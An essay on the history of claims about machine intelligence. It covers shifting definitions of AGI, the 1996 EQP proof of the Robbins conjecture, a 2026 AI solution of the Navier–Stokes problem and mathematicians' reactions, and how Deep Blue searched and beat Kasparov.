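Goertzel liked that the name echoed the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he also saw problems with the name. No real system can be completely general, and intelligence had no agreed definition (Legg and a colleague had collected more than 70). In a 2010 conference paper, Goertzel tried to reduce the confusion by formally separating how general an intelligence is from how great it is, but popular usage has since combined the two.

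### How the meaning of AGI has slipped

In September 2026, after OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra might amount to AGI, *Scientific American* asked what the term still meant. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reported that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacked essential faculties.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds the first view. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, and he had already argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that AGI had arrived. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Agüera y Arcas thinks this task, though it sounds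 as specialised as chess, demands so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters it can do an open-ended range of other things.

Musser objects that language is a separate faculty in people. Some patients with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. If so, language may be a better proxy for general ability in these machines than in people, which would reverse the usual worry about judging machines by human tests.

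Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, thinks today's systems don't qualify. In his view, a truly intelligent system would reason better than we do after reading far less than the whole internet. This standard concerns how efficiently a system learns, which Gubrud's definition did not mention. A system might do every job in Gubrud's list and still fail Bach's test.

Goertzel also thinks Astra lacks a creative spark. He found that it did only what he could have done himself, but faster. This was one expert's impression two weeks after the model's release. The second criticism is also odd for a machine that is supposed to have roughly human ability, since doing what a capable person can do, but faster, is much of what Gubrud had in mind.

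According to Agüera y Arcas, many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, ability well beyond ours. The two ideas were closely related from the beginning, though Musser presents their fusion as recent. Gubrud described systems that could "rival or surpass" the brain, and he argued that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine doesn't tire and its owners can copy it instead of schooling each new one for twenty years. But some people no longer consider human-level ability enough to count as AGI.

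Musser also writes that the field used to redefine the boundary between people and machines after every advance, and that the leading companies are now trying to erase it. The article names nobody who held one definition of AGI and then exchanged it for a harder one. Agüera y Arcas defended the same view in 2026 as in 2023. Much of the shift in meaning probably came from new users, because a term once used by a small group of researchers now matters to investors, executives and a worried public, who never agreed to the original definitions.

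Agüera y Arcas says other people use "AGI" to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Gubrud explicitly left consciousness out, and Goertzel avoided "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for a question about minds, which people now also ask about AGI.

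## The Robbins proof, 1996: a machine settles an open problem

In October 1996 a program called EQP proved a theorem that mathematicians had been attempting, on and off, since the 1930s. The theorems the Logic Theorist proved, by contrast, had already been in print for more than forty years. EQP's proof came 28 years after the deadline Newell and Simon had set for a computer to find an important new theorem, and it is debatable whether this one was important enough to count.

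### One equation in place of another

Boolean algebra treats statements joined by "or" and "not" in much the way that school algebra treats numbers. Read x + y as "x or y", and n(x) as "not x". The subject has many laws, such as n(n(x)) = x, but in 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that they all follow from three equations:

- x + y = y + x
- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

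The first two say that order and grouping make no difference. The third says that x amounts to "x and not y, or x and y". Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace it:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The Robbins equation holds when + means "or" and n means "not". Then n(x + y) means that x and y are both false, and n(x + n(y)) means that x is false and y is true. Joined with "or", they mean that x is false, whatever y is, and negating that gives x.

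The other direction is the hard part. A system with its own "sum" and its own n might obey the first two equations and Robbins's, yet break another law of Boolean algebra. To rule this out, someone had to derive Huntington's third equation from the other three without relying on what "or" and "not" mean. According to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996), Robbins and Huntington could not do it. The logician Alfred Tarski also worked on the problem and gave it to graduate students and visiting mathematicians.

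Steve Winker took up the Robbins problem in 1979. Larry Wos, an automated reasoning researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, suggested that he look for extra conditions that would force a system obeying Robbins's equation to be Boolean. Argonne's programs easily showed that n(n(x)) = x was one such condition. Winker then found much weaker ones and proved by hand that they were sufficient, using ideas from the programs' searches. McCune's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* presents these results as a chain in which each uses the one before. A system obeying Robbins's equation is Boolean if it contains an element C for which C + C = C, two elements C and D for which C + D = C, or even two for which n(C + D) = n(C).

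Every Boolean algebra contains such a pair, because D can be "false", which changes nothing when added to C. Winker had reduced the problem to showing that every algebra satisfying Robbins's equation also contains one, but nobody knew whether this was true. McCune reported no significant mathematical progress between Winker's work in the early 1980s and 1996.

### How EQP searched

William McCune wrote EQP, short for "equational prover", at Argonne. He gave it Robbins's equation and the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x). The program then derived equations until one contradicted the assumption.

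Its basic step was to find values for the letters that make part of one equation identical to a whole side of another. For example, write Robbins's equation again with different letters:

n(n(p + q) + n(p + n(q))) = p

Now let p be n(x + y) and let q be x + n(y). The part n(p + n(q)) becomes n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))), which is the left side of the original equation, so x can take its place. The result is a new equation:

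n(n(n(x + y) + x + n(y)) + x) = n(x + y)

Each new equation can combine with all the earlier ones, so their number soon becomes unmanageable. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, explains how McCune limited this growth. The program used equations with one long side and one short side to shorten other expressions. It also skipped some steps that repeated work it could have done earlier.

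EQP also treated sums that differ only in order or grouping as the same, so it did not have to derive every rearrangement separately. But this makes matching harder. There are 1,044,569 ways to match x + x + x with y + z + u + v, and McCune added a restriction that left only 139. He also limited the size of the equations the program kept. Both heuristics could in principle have discarded a step the proof needed.

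The successful search ended on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, and used about 30 megabytes of memory. The proof has 15 steps. McCune had made many runs, adjusting the settings after looking at the output, and *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes his warning that it was not a matter of "pushing a button". But he did not know the proof in advance, so he could not have steered the program towards it.

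McCune considered any proof found by a program questionable until someone had checked it. He used EQP's result to guide another Argonne program, Otter, to a more detailed proof of the same theorem. A third program, simple enough for people to inspect, then checked every step of Otter's proof.

### Creative, or only a search?

Gina Kolata reported the result in the *New York Times* on 10 December 1996, writing that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Her wording applies "creative" to an imaginary human author but stops short of applying it to the program. Wos, however, told the paper that the proof was "a sign of power, of reasoning power", and he thought it a far bigger achievement than beating chess masters. Robbins, who was 81, said he was glad he had lived long enough to see it.

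McCune was more modest about what he had built, and said it was best to think of a computer as "just another colleague", sometimes helpful but often not. Kolata had written that the conjectures computers had proved before were easy ones. Argonne National Laboratory, where McCune worked, disputed this in *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, which said that many of those earlier proofs were quite difficult. Kolata's article thus praised the newest machine proof while discounting the older ones. Argonne's page also says that the Robbins theorem had a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones, so "important new theorem" is a generous description.

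Others, including Bill Dubuque of MIT, thought the proof changed nothing. In *brute-force vs. intuition* (1996), a post to an internet discussion group, Dubuque answered the news by reposting a message he had written after a match between the chess computer Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov. The message contrasted brute-force search with intuition in chess and mathematics, and he said that nothing needed adding "even in light of" the Robbins proof. He had made this objection before he heard of the proof, so he cannot have invented it to explain the success away.

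The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, also call the method brute force, which for them includes any refinement of generating candidates and testing them. They add that the Robbins problem was logically simple. If Huntington's equation follows from the others, some finite derivation shows it, and a program that tries every possible derivation will eventually find it. It was therefore possible to tell in advance that brute force might solve the problem.

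This is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Any theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms has a finite derivation, and a program that went through all derivations would eventually find it, though that might take billions of years. The same description would fit nearly all the theorems in a university library. EQP should be judged by how it reached the answer in eight days, which it did partly because McCune had it ignore most of the possibilities. Because it ignored so many, its search was only partly brute force in the ordinary sense. But the selection followed general rules about size and matching that reflected no idea about why Robbins's conjecture might be true, so people who wanted to see mathematical insight in the machine had good reason to be disappointed.

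### Proofs that nobody can take in

Mathematicians had already argued about a computer proof twenty years earlier. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map of connected countries so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie had noticed this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England.

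They supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, the computer helped check that one could replace the map with a smaller one and turn any four-colouring of the smaller map into a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because the original was supposed to be the smallest without one, so the original has one too, which is a contradiction. The outline is easy to follow, but no person could work through all the cases.

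Many mathematicians found this deeply unsatisfying, according to *Four Color Map Problem* (2000), an article in a journal for mathematics teachers. Some suspected that a counterexample might still turn up, and said they had seen only the results of an "experiment" on a computer. Others complained that the proof was not simple, beautiful or elegant. Later work answered only the first complaint. According to *The 4-Colour Theorem*, a page from the University of Regina, people have checked the result independently with different techniques and computers, but many mathematicians also want a proof to explain why a result must be true, and the known proofs are far from doing that. Thomas (1998), who had helped to find a newer proof, still wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

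The dispute over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with whether machines think. They had worked out the strategy and the computer did the repetitive work, so its part involved little that anyone might have called intelligence. The critics wanted an explanation, and they would have made the same complaint if a thousand clerks had done the computer's work.

EQP's proof was short enough to print on a page, but several steps involve substitutions so long and unnatural that checking them by hand is close to impossible. Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, rewrote the algebra in a new notation so that people could fill in the steps and understand them. He claimed that this opened to people an area of mathematics that only computers had been able to enter. A. Mann wrote out a complete proof in 2003, and Wampler-Doty's *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* later put that version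 into a form that a computer can check. An unintelligible proof can therefore become understandable, though in this case people had to explain it.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Readers could dismiss the Robbins problem as obscure, but not the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution with a computer-checked proof. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force.

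Two years earlier, in 2024, Dean and Naibo had argued that finding proofs is inherently difficult for any computer, and wrote that they knew of no high-profile open problem that computing technology could reasonably claim to have resolved. Their list of such problems included Navier–Stokes. They accepted that if machines did resolve one, people would have reason to question whether the argument mattered in practice. The result contradicted their expectation that AI would manage only logically simpler problems. It did not refute their theorems, which concern a general method for settling every mathematical question and so are compatible with any single success. This is one of the few cases in which sceptics named in advance the achievement that would count against them.

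Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It does not mention Navier–Stokes, but Howlett (2026) connects the two in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

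The signatories are discussing what mathematics is for, and they never say that the machines lack intelligence. Their view still looks like the AI effect, since a famous problem lost some of its importance just as a machine solved it, but their argument about the proxy is reasonable. In the past, they write, solving a famous problem was "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching. A person can hardly solve such a problem without learning something that others can learn too. If a machine can do so without anyone learning anything, its solution is weaker evidence that anybody's understanding has grown.

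Mathematicians had also valued understanding above results long before 2026. In a well-known 1994 essay, William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, rejected the question of how mathematicians prove theorems and asked instead how they advance human understanding, as Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. The critics of the four-colour proof had wanted much the same thing. In the months before the Navier–Stokes result, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had already called for action on AI's effects on research. Harris, who co-wrote the declaration, argued in June 2026 in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics "is to expand human understanding".

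It is less clear that mathematicians in general ever agreed on this. Dean and Naibo treated finding proofs as a central goal of mathematics and thought the point hardly needed defending. They cited David Hilbert's slogan of 1930, "We must know, we will know". The Fields Medal has often gone to people who solved famous problems. Maryna Viazovska, one of the signatories, won hers largely for finding the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. A prize committee may reward such work for its ideas, but the public could understandably think the prize was for the solution.

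Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, refused to sign partly for this reason. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he says that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while others work on problems in order to understand. He counts himself among those whose temperament the letter seems to call wrong. He had described this range of attitudes 25 years earlier, so he didn't invent it for the occasion.

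Gowers had reasons to regret what the machines had done. His group at Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, which was also Newell and Simon's aim. Language models now prove such theorems without any of the group's insights, and Gowers admits that this has removed one of the main motives for the work. He still thinks the project is worthwhile for what it could reveal about human thinking, but he does not belittle the models' results on the grounds that their method is different.

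On this evidence, the declaration mostly restates an old value that has become more urgent. While only people solved famous problems, those who wanted answers and those who wanted understanding could admire the same proof, and seldom had to say which mattered more. The signatories have now said that understanding matters more, and have presented the view of one part of the profession as the primary goal of the whole. That is a shift of emphasis, but to call it a redefinition, one would need to find a signatory who had earlier said that solving such a problem would be enough.

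Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the standard to move the other way. In his reply in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a proof, have always changed. The human proof of the classification of the finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may likewise take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces. The Robbins proof suggests that such work can succeed, but slowly. Kauffman's readable version of a 15-step proof appeared five years after EQP found it, and the signatories complain that the new solutions are arriving much faster than that.

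## Deep Blue: what a chess victory was expected to prove, and how it was won

Seven months after EQP finished its proof, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. People had been arguing about chess machines for more than two centuries, whereas few outside mathematics had heard of the Robbins problem. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built a figure in Turkish dress that played strong chess. He presented it as an automaton, but a person hidden inside chose the moves. Audiences across Europe went to see it for decades. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) attributes the fascination partly to chess's standing as the summit of human intellect. People took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, so a machine that played well seemed to raise questions about human nature.

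Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton, must contain a person because it sometimes lost, whereas a real chess machine would always win. By that reasoning, perfect play would have shown that no mind was involved.

### Predictions about what chess would show

The modern debate begins with Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon rejected Poe's argument that a true chess machine would always win, because a machine that wins only sometimes is easier to build. He thought a chess program might have no practical importance, but hoped it would help with other problems, such as translation and logical deduction. He considered chess a good place to start because it has exact rules and a clear goal, is neither trivial nor too hard, and suits a digital computer.

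He also chose chess because people generally believed that playing it skilfully required thinking. He wrote that a chess machine would make them either accept mechanised thought or "further restrict our concept" of thinking, but he did not say which would be right. The word "further" suggests that he thought they had already narrowed the concept. He also did not regard a chess machine as a complete thinker. In Scientific American in the same year, he wrote that its chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes.

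In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further. They called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to Ensmenger, Simon was still making this claim in 1973. The early programmers were trying to make machines choose moves roughly as people do. The claim is plausible if that is the only way a machine can win, but it doesn't allow for other ways.

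Simon and Newell also made the best-known forecast about chess. In a lecture on 14 November 1957, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important theorem and one would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his other two predictions, that critics would find aesthetic value in computer music and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs.

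The chess forecast was off by thirty years, but it was only about timing. In the same lecture Simon said that thinking machines already existed, so he and Newell did not need a chess victory to convince them. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport, who was writing about Turing's test, asked Simon where the prediction had appeared. Simon replied that the reasons behind the predictions "had nothing to do with the Turing Test" and that in the same position he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998).

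In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on correspondence chess, called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists breed drosophila, a fruit fly, because it is cheap and convenient, and they hope to learn about heredity in general. By this analogy, chess is valuable to AI for what researchers learn from it, so a program that won the championship but taught them little would be a disappointment, as John McCarthy later complained. Ensmenger argues that chess tournaments encouraged researchers to concentrate on deep search and neglect methods with wider uses.

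Hofstadter tied chess to general intelligence most directly. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. He guessed that such a program would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He offered this as speculation, but a program that could only play chess would prove him wrong if it beat everyone.

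Others had never accepted chess as sufficient proof of intelligence. Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi told Turing so in 1949, and by 1950 he was proposing a test based on conversation. John Searle argued in 1980 that no program, however well it played, was proof of a mind. Most of the people who expected a chess victory to prove something important were computer scientists and, by 1997, journalists.

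### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that digital computers would get very far at chess. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) pointed out that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. He wrote that, with only two years left before Simon's deadline, "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

Dreyfus argued that progress had stalled because chess programs could not adequately judge whether a piece was in danger. That depends on what defends the piece, whether capturing it would expose a king, who is ahead and who is attacking, and some of these factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. In his view, a program that judges each factor separately will play crudely, and one that tries to take them all into account will get stuck in circular reasoning. Human players avoid this by making the idea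 of danger only as precise as the decision requires. Dreyfus therefore put chess among the activities that digital computers could manage only to a small extent, though he thought draughts was simple enough for them.

In 1967 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) reports that he called himself a rank amateur, so his loss showed that a program could now beat an amateur, but not that the program was strong. A computing newsletter printed the game with his remark about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that the remark was a statement of fact, not a prediction. That was true of the remark, but he had also written that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

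Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, asked whether Dreyfus would count Mac Hack as a significant development. If Dreyfus said yes, he would have been wrong about chess and his method would be suspect. Papert imagined him saying no, because the program was not yet world champion and did not think as people do. This imagined answer shows that people in the field knew of the objection 29 years before a machine beat the world champion, but it is not evidence of what Dreyfus believed.

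Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position and about seven in draughts, and how much the difference matters depends on the size of the computer. Even if chess was beyond the machines of 1965, one could ask what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do.

### How a program chooses a move

Early chess programs tried to imitate human thinking. According to Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s, first showed that relying on hardware speed might be more fruitful. But Chess 4.5 and its successors, including Deep Blue, still followed the basic plan in Shannon's paper.

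The program looks a certain number of half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) and scores each position it reaches with an evaluation function. In Shannon's illustrative formula, a queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The program adds up the value of its own pieces and subtracts the value of the opponent's. It also deducts half a point for each of its badly placed pawns and adds a tenth of a point for each move it could make, and does the reverse for the opponent's.

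The program then works backwards from these scores to the current position, using a procedure called minimax. On its own turns it takes the highest score, and on the opponent's turns it takes the lowest, since the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black replies as well as possible, White's moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first.

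Minimax examines all nine final positions in this example, but a method called alpha-beta pruning can choose the same move after examining five. The program examines all three replies to White's first move and finds that the move is worth +1. If the first reply to the second move gives −7, the program can ignore the other two, because Black will never allow White more than −7 and White already has a move worth +1. If the first reply to White's third move gives −6, the program can drop that move as well.

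Alpha-beta pruning always gives the same answer as minimax, so unlike a heuristic it never discards the best move. How much work it saves depends on the order in which the program searches the moves. It saves nothing if the program always starts with the worst move. The chips in Deep Blue therefore searched captures first, beginning with low-value pieces taking high-value ones.

### The arithmetic

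Minimax has to examine the whole search tree, which has *b*^*d* positions if there are *b* legal moves at each turn and the search is *d* half-moves deep. If *d* is even and the moves are perfectly ordered, alpha-beta examines only 2 × *b*^(*d*/2) − 1 positions. Shannon's example has three moves at each turn and a depth of two half-moves, which gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, the designers' own account, report that during the 1997 match the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute. In three minutes it could look about 12 half-moves ahead along every line. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position and Ensmenger uses 38. With 35, the figures are as follows:

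- Twelve half-moves produce 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, lines of play.
- In three minutes Deep Blue could examine 126 million × 180, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁰, positions.
- Without pruning, that is enough for six half-moves (35⁶ is about 1.8 × 10⁹) but not for seven (35⁷ is about 6.4 × 10¹⁰).
- With perfectly ordered alpha-beta pruning, twelve half-moves take 2 × 35⁶ − 1, or about 3.7 × 10⁹, positions.

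Without pruning, Deep Blue would have needed about 850 years to look 12 half-moves ahead. Speed alone would have let it look less than seven half-moves ahead, and pruning nearly doubled that. It examined about six times as many positions as it would have needed to with perfect move ordering, partly because its ordering was imperfect and partly because it looked much further along some lines. These figures are rough because the number of legal moves varies and the program also saved work by storing results for positions it might reach again by a different route.

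Hsu gives a higher figure of close to 40 billion positions per move. That implies a little over 200 million a second, near the speed IBM announced before the match. The measured average better reflects how fast Deep Blue searched during the games.

By the same arithmetic, a machine ten times as fast can look only about 1.3 half-moves further ahead, even with perfect move ordering. Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000 positions a second in 1988. Making it 180 times as fast would have let it look about three half-moves further ahead.

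### Chips, chess knowledge and forcing lines

Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, which controlled 480 chips built only to play chess. The search had three layers. One processor, the master, searched the first few half-moves and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. They searched a few more and passed their positions to the chips, which searched the rest. In Hsu's example of a search 12 half-moves deep, each layer handles four. With pruning, searching four half-moves multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand, instead of the 1.5 million that minimax would require.

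Each chip could examine at least two million positions a second, so together they could in theory have examined about a billion. Their actual speed was far lower because a pruned search is hard to divide among hundreds of chips. The moves one chip can skip are not known until other chips have returned their results, and the master processor could not distribute work fast enough.

The chips also contained most of the machine's chess knowledge. They recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and the designers set most of the features' values by hand. For example, a rook is stronger on a file, one of the board's eight columns, when none of its own pawns blocks it. The chips could also recognise a pawn that blocked the file but might move off it by capturing an enemy pawn. The rook then received about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues call this feature critically important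 in the second game of the 1997 match.

Deep Blue evaluated a position essentially by adding up separate values, although it adjusted some of them to the situation. Dreyfus had argued that judging factors separately would make a program play crudely. He was right that nobody could give a program a complete definition of danger, but search made up for much of the crudeness. A program doesn't need a general definition of when its queen is in danger if it can search ahead and find the opponent's capture.

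Stopping the search at a fixed depth causes a problem Shannon had already noticed. If White takes Black's queen on the last half-move, White seems to be a queen ahead, although Black is about to take White's queen in return. Deep Blue's chips therefore continued the search through captures and some checks until the position was quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this made a program play as well as one that searched four half-moves deeper. It usually requires examining only two to four times as many positions.

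The designers also wanted Deep Blue to search much further along forcing lines, in which one player makes threats that leave the other few sensible replies. Deep Thought had lost a correspondence game to the chess master Mike Valvo, who had clearly seen further ahead. Deep Blue awarded credit when a player had only one good move, or very few, and searched further once enough credit had built up. It counted each player's credit separately, because a shared total would have grown so quickly along the line in which both sides play their best moves that the search might never have ended.

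In 1997 these extensions took the search to about 40 half-moves along some lines, but the designers found that they reduced its depth everywhere else by about two half-moves. Deep Blue used brute force to search every line to a minimum depth, which guarded against simple mistakes, and heuristics to decide where to look further. "Brute force" is therefore a fair description of how it searched the first 12 half-moves, but not of its deeper search along forcing lines.

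Some of the machine's play came directly from people. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had beaten a smaller version of Deep Blue 2–0, worked with three other grandmasters to prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Outside the book, the program used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently and with success. When one move had a much larger bonus than the others, the program could play it without searching. None of the openings the team prepared specially for Kasparov came up in the 1997 match.

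Shannon's complaint that a chess machine would not learn from its mistakes still largely applied to Deep Blue 47 years later. Its designers set some of the program's values automatically before the match, but between games they adjusted the program themselves.

### The 1996 match and the changes that followed

Kasparov had easily beaten Deep Thought in two games in 1989. In February 1996 he played the first version of Deep Blue in Philadelphia, for a prize fund of $500,000. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes the shock when the machine won the opening game, the first that a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The score was 2–2 after four games. By then, according to Hsu, Kasparov had identified the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily to take the match 4–2.

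| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second | 50–100 million | 126 million on average |
| Features recognised | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Result | Kasparov won 4–2 | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ |

The new machine was at most about two and a half times as fast, which by the arithmetic above let it search about half a half-move deeper, so extra speed probably explains little of the improvement. Campbell and colleagues had decided that the search was good enough, and spent most of the fifteen months between the matches improving how the machine evaluated positions. Many of the new features addressed weaknesses that Kasparov and Benjamin had exposed.

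### The 1997 match

The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, with a prize fund of $1.1 million. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. The press presented the match as a test of whether people were still more intelligent than machines, and *Newsweek* put it on the cover as "The Brain's Last Stand".

Kasparov won the first game. He gave up a rook for a less valuable piece and a pawn to get better-placed pieces, because he believed computers misjudged such exchanges. In the second game he aimed for a closed position, where pawns block the lines of attack and computers had a reputation for playing badly, but Deep Blue outplayed him.

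In the most discussed moment of the second game, Deep Blue could have won material with its queen but moved a bishop instead. The queen move would have given Kasparov active play. During the match he hinted that a person might have intervened, and he later wrote that the machine had shown a human sense of danger. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the move to Deep Blue's search. It first rated the queen move highest, but that move's score fell as the search continued. The program was designed to keep searching when the score of its best move dropped sharply, so it spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of the usual three. It found that the bishop move kept its gains without giving Kasparov the same chances.

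Kasparov resigned the game without noticing that he could have drawn it by perpetual check, an endless series of attacks on the king. Chess players on the internet discovered the draw, and his team told him over lunch the next day. He found it suspicious that a machine could find the bishop move but miss an easy draw. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that Deep Blue's search reached far enough to cover the consequences of the bishop move but stopped a few half-moves short of the draw.

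The next three games were drawn, although later analysis found at least one win that Kasparov had missed in the fourth. In the sixth, he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move, probably by playing two familiar moves in the wrong order. He resigned after 19 moves, in less than an hour. The result of the deciding game therefore owed more to Kasparov's collapse than to the machine's ability.

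The victory won Deep Blue's team the Fredkin prize for beating the human world champion in a regulation match, a condition that concerned chess and not intelligence. It was less conclusive as evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. Half the games were drawn, and a six-game match between equally strong players who draw half their games still has a 77 per cent chance of producing a winner. But chess programs have since become stronger than any human player without general intelligence, so Hofstadter was wrong to guess that they would need it.

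## Reactions to Deep Blue: is brute-force search intelligence?

The argument over Deep Blue's intelligence began in the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, fifteen months before the machine won a match. Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily take it. He thought this "a wonderful and extremely human move", because it damaged his pawn structure and opened up the board, even though Deep Blue had no obvious way to win the pawn back. In his Time essay *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that he could feel and even smell that intelligence across the table.

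Kasparov later learned that the machine had calculated every line through to its recovery of the pawn six moves later, so the move was not a sacrifice in its calculations. This reassured him, though he said he had no time to settle whether a move is intelligent if a machine makes it for completely different reasons than a human would. During one match, he had been in the position of both observers Turing described, first as the opponent who sees only the moves and then as the person who has found out the rules.

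Kasparov also used the discovery in the remaining games, since a program that relies on calculation should do badly when the consequences of a move lie beyond its search. In one game he slightly changed the move order of a well-known opening. The machine could not relate the new position to similar ones in its database and failed to find a good plan. This weakness gave him a better reason to think less of the machine than the mere fact that it had a mechanism.

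### Verdicts on the first match

After Kasparov won the 1996 match, the New York Times asked several experts what the one game Deep Blue had won meant, in a report the Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Herbert Simon said he would call Deep Blue's play thinking, because it combined fast calculation with some ability to recognise and discard useless possibilities. He admitted that in 1957 he had expected machines to match people through selective search, not brute force. But he had believed in thinking machines since the Logic Theorist, so his standard for thinking had hardly changed.

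John Searle replied that he could say the same about his pocket calculator. He argued that chess is mathematically trivial because both players see everything and every position has a best move. That is true in principle, but nobody can work out the best move in most positions, so chess is still hard for any actual player. Searle's main objection was that human intelligence requires consciousness, and that Deep Blue, unlike a human player, did not worry about its next move or whether a spouse was bored. He had held since 1980 that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind, so he didn't need to argue that chess was trivial.

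In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter ranked chess with music and literature as a creative activity and guessed that an unbeatable chess program would need general intelligence. He later changed his mind, saying, "I used to think chess required thought." He now thought a machine could play chess well without deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings.

This is the clearest case so far of one person holding different standards before and after a machine's success, but the change was reasonable. He had seen a machine that could do nothing else play chess at close to championship level, so he could either credit Deep Blue with abilities it plainly lacked or give up his belief about chess. Not everyone had shared that belief. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the 1979 prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even then, though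 he allowed that hindsight might have affected his memory.

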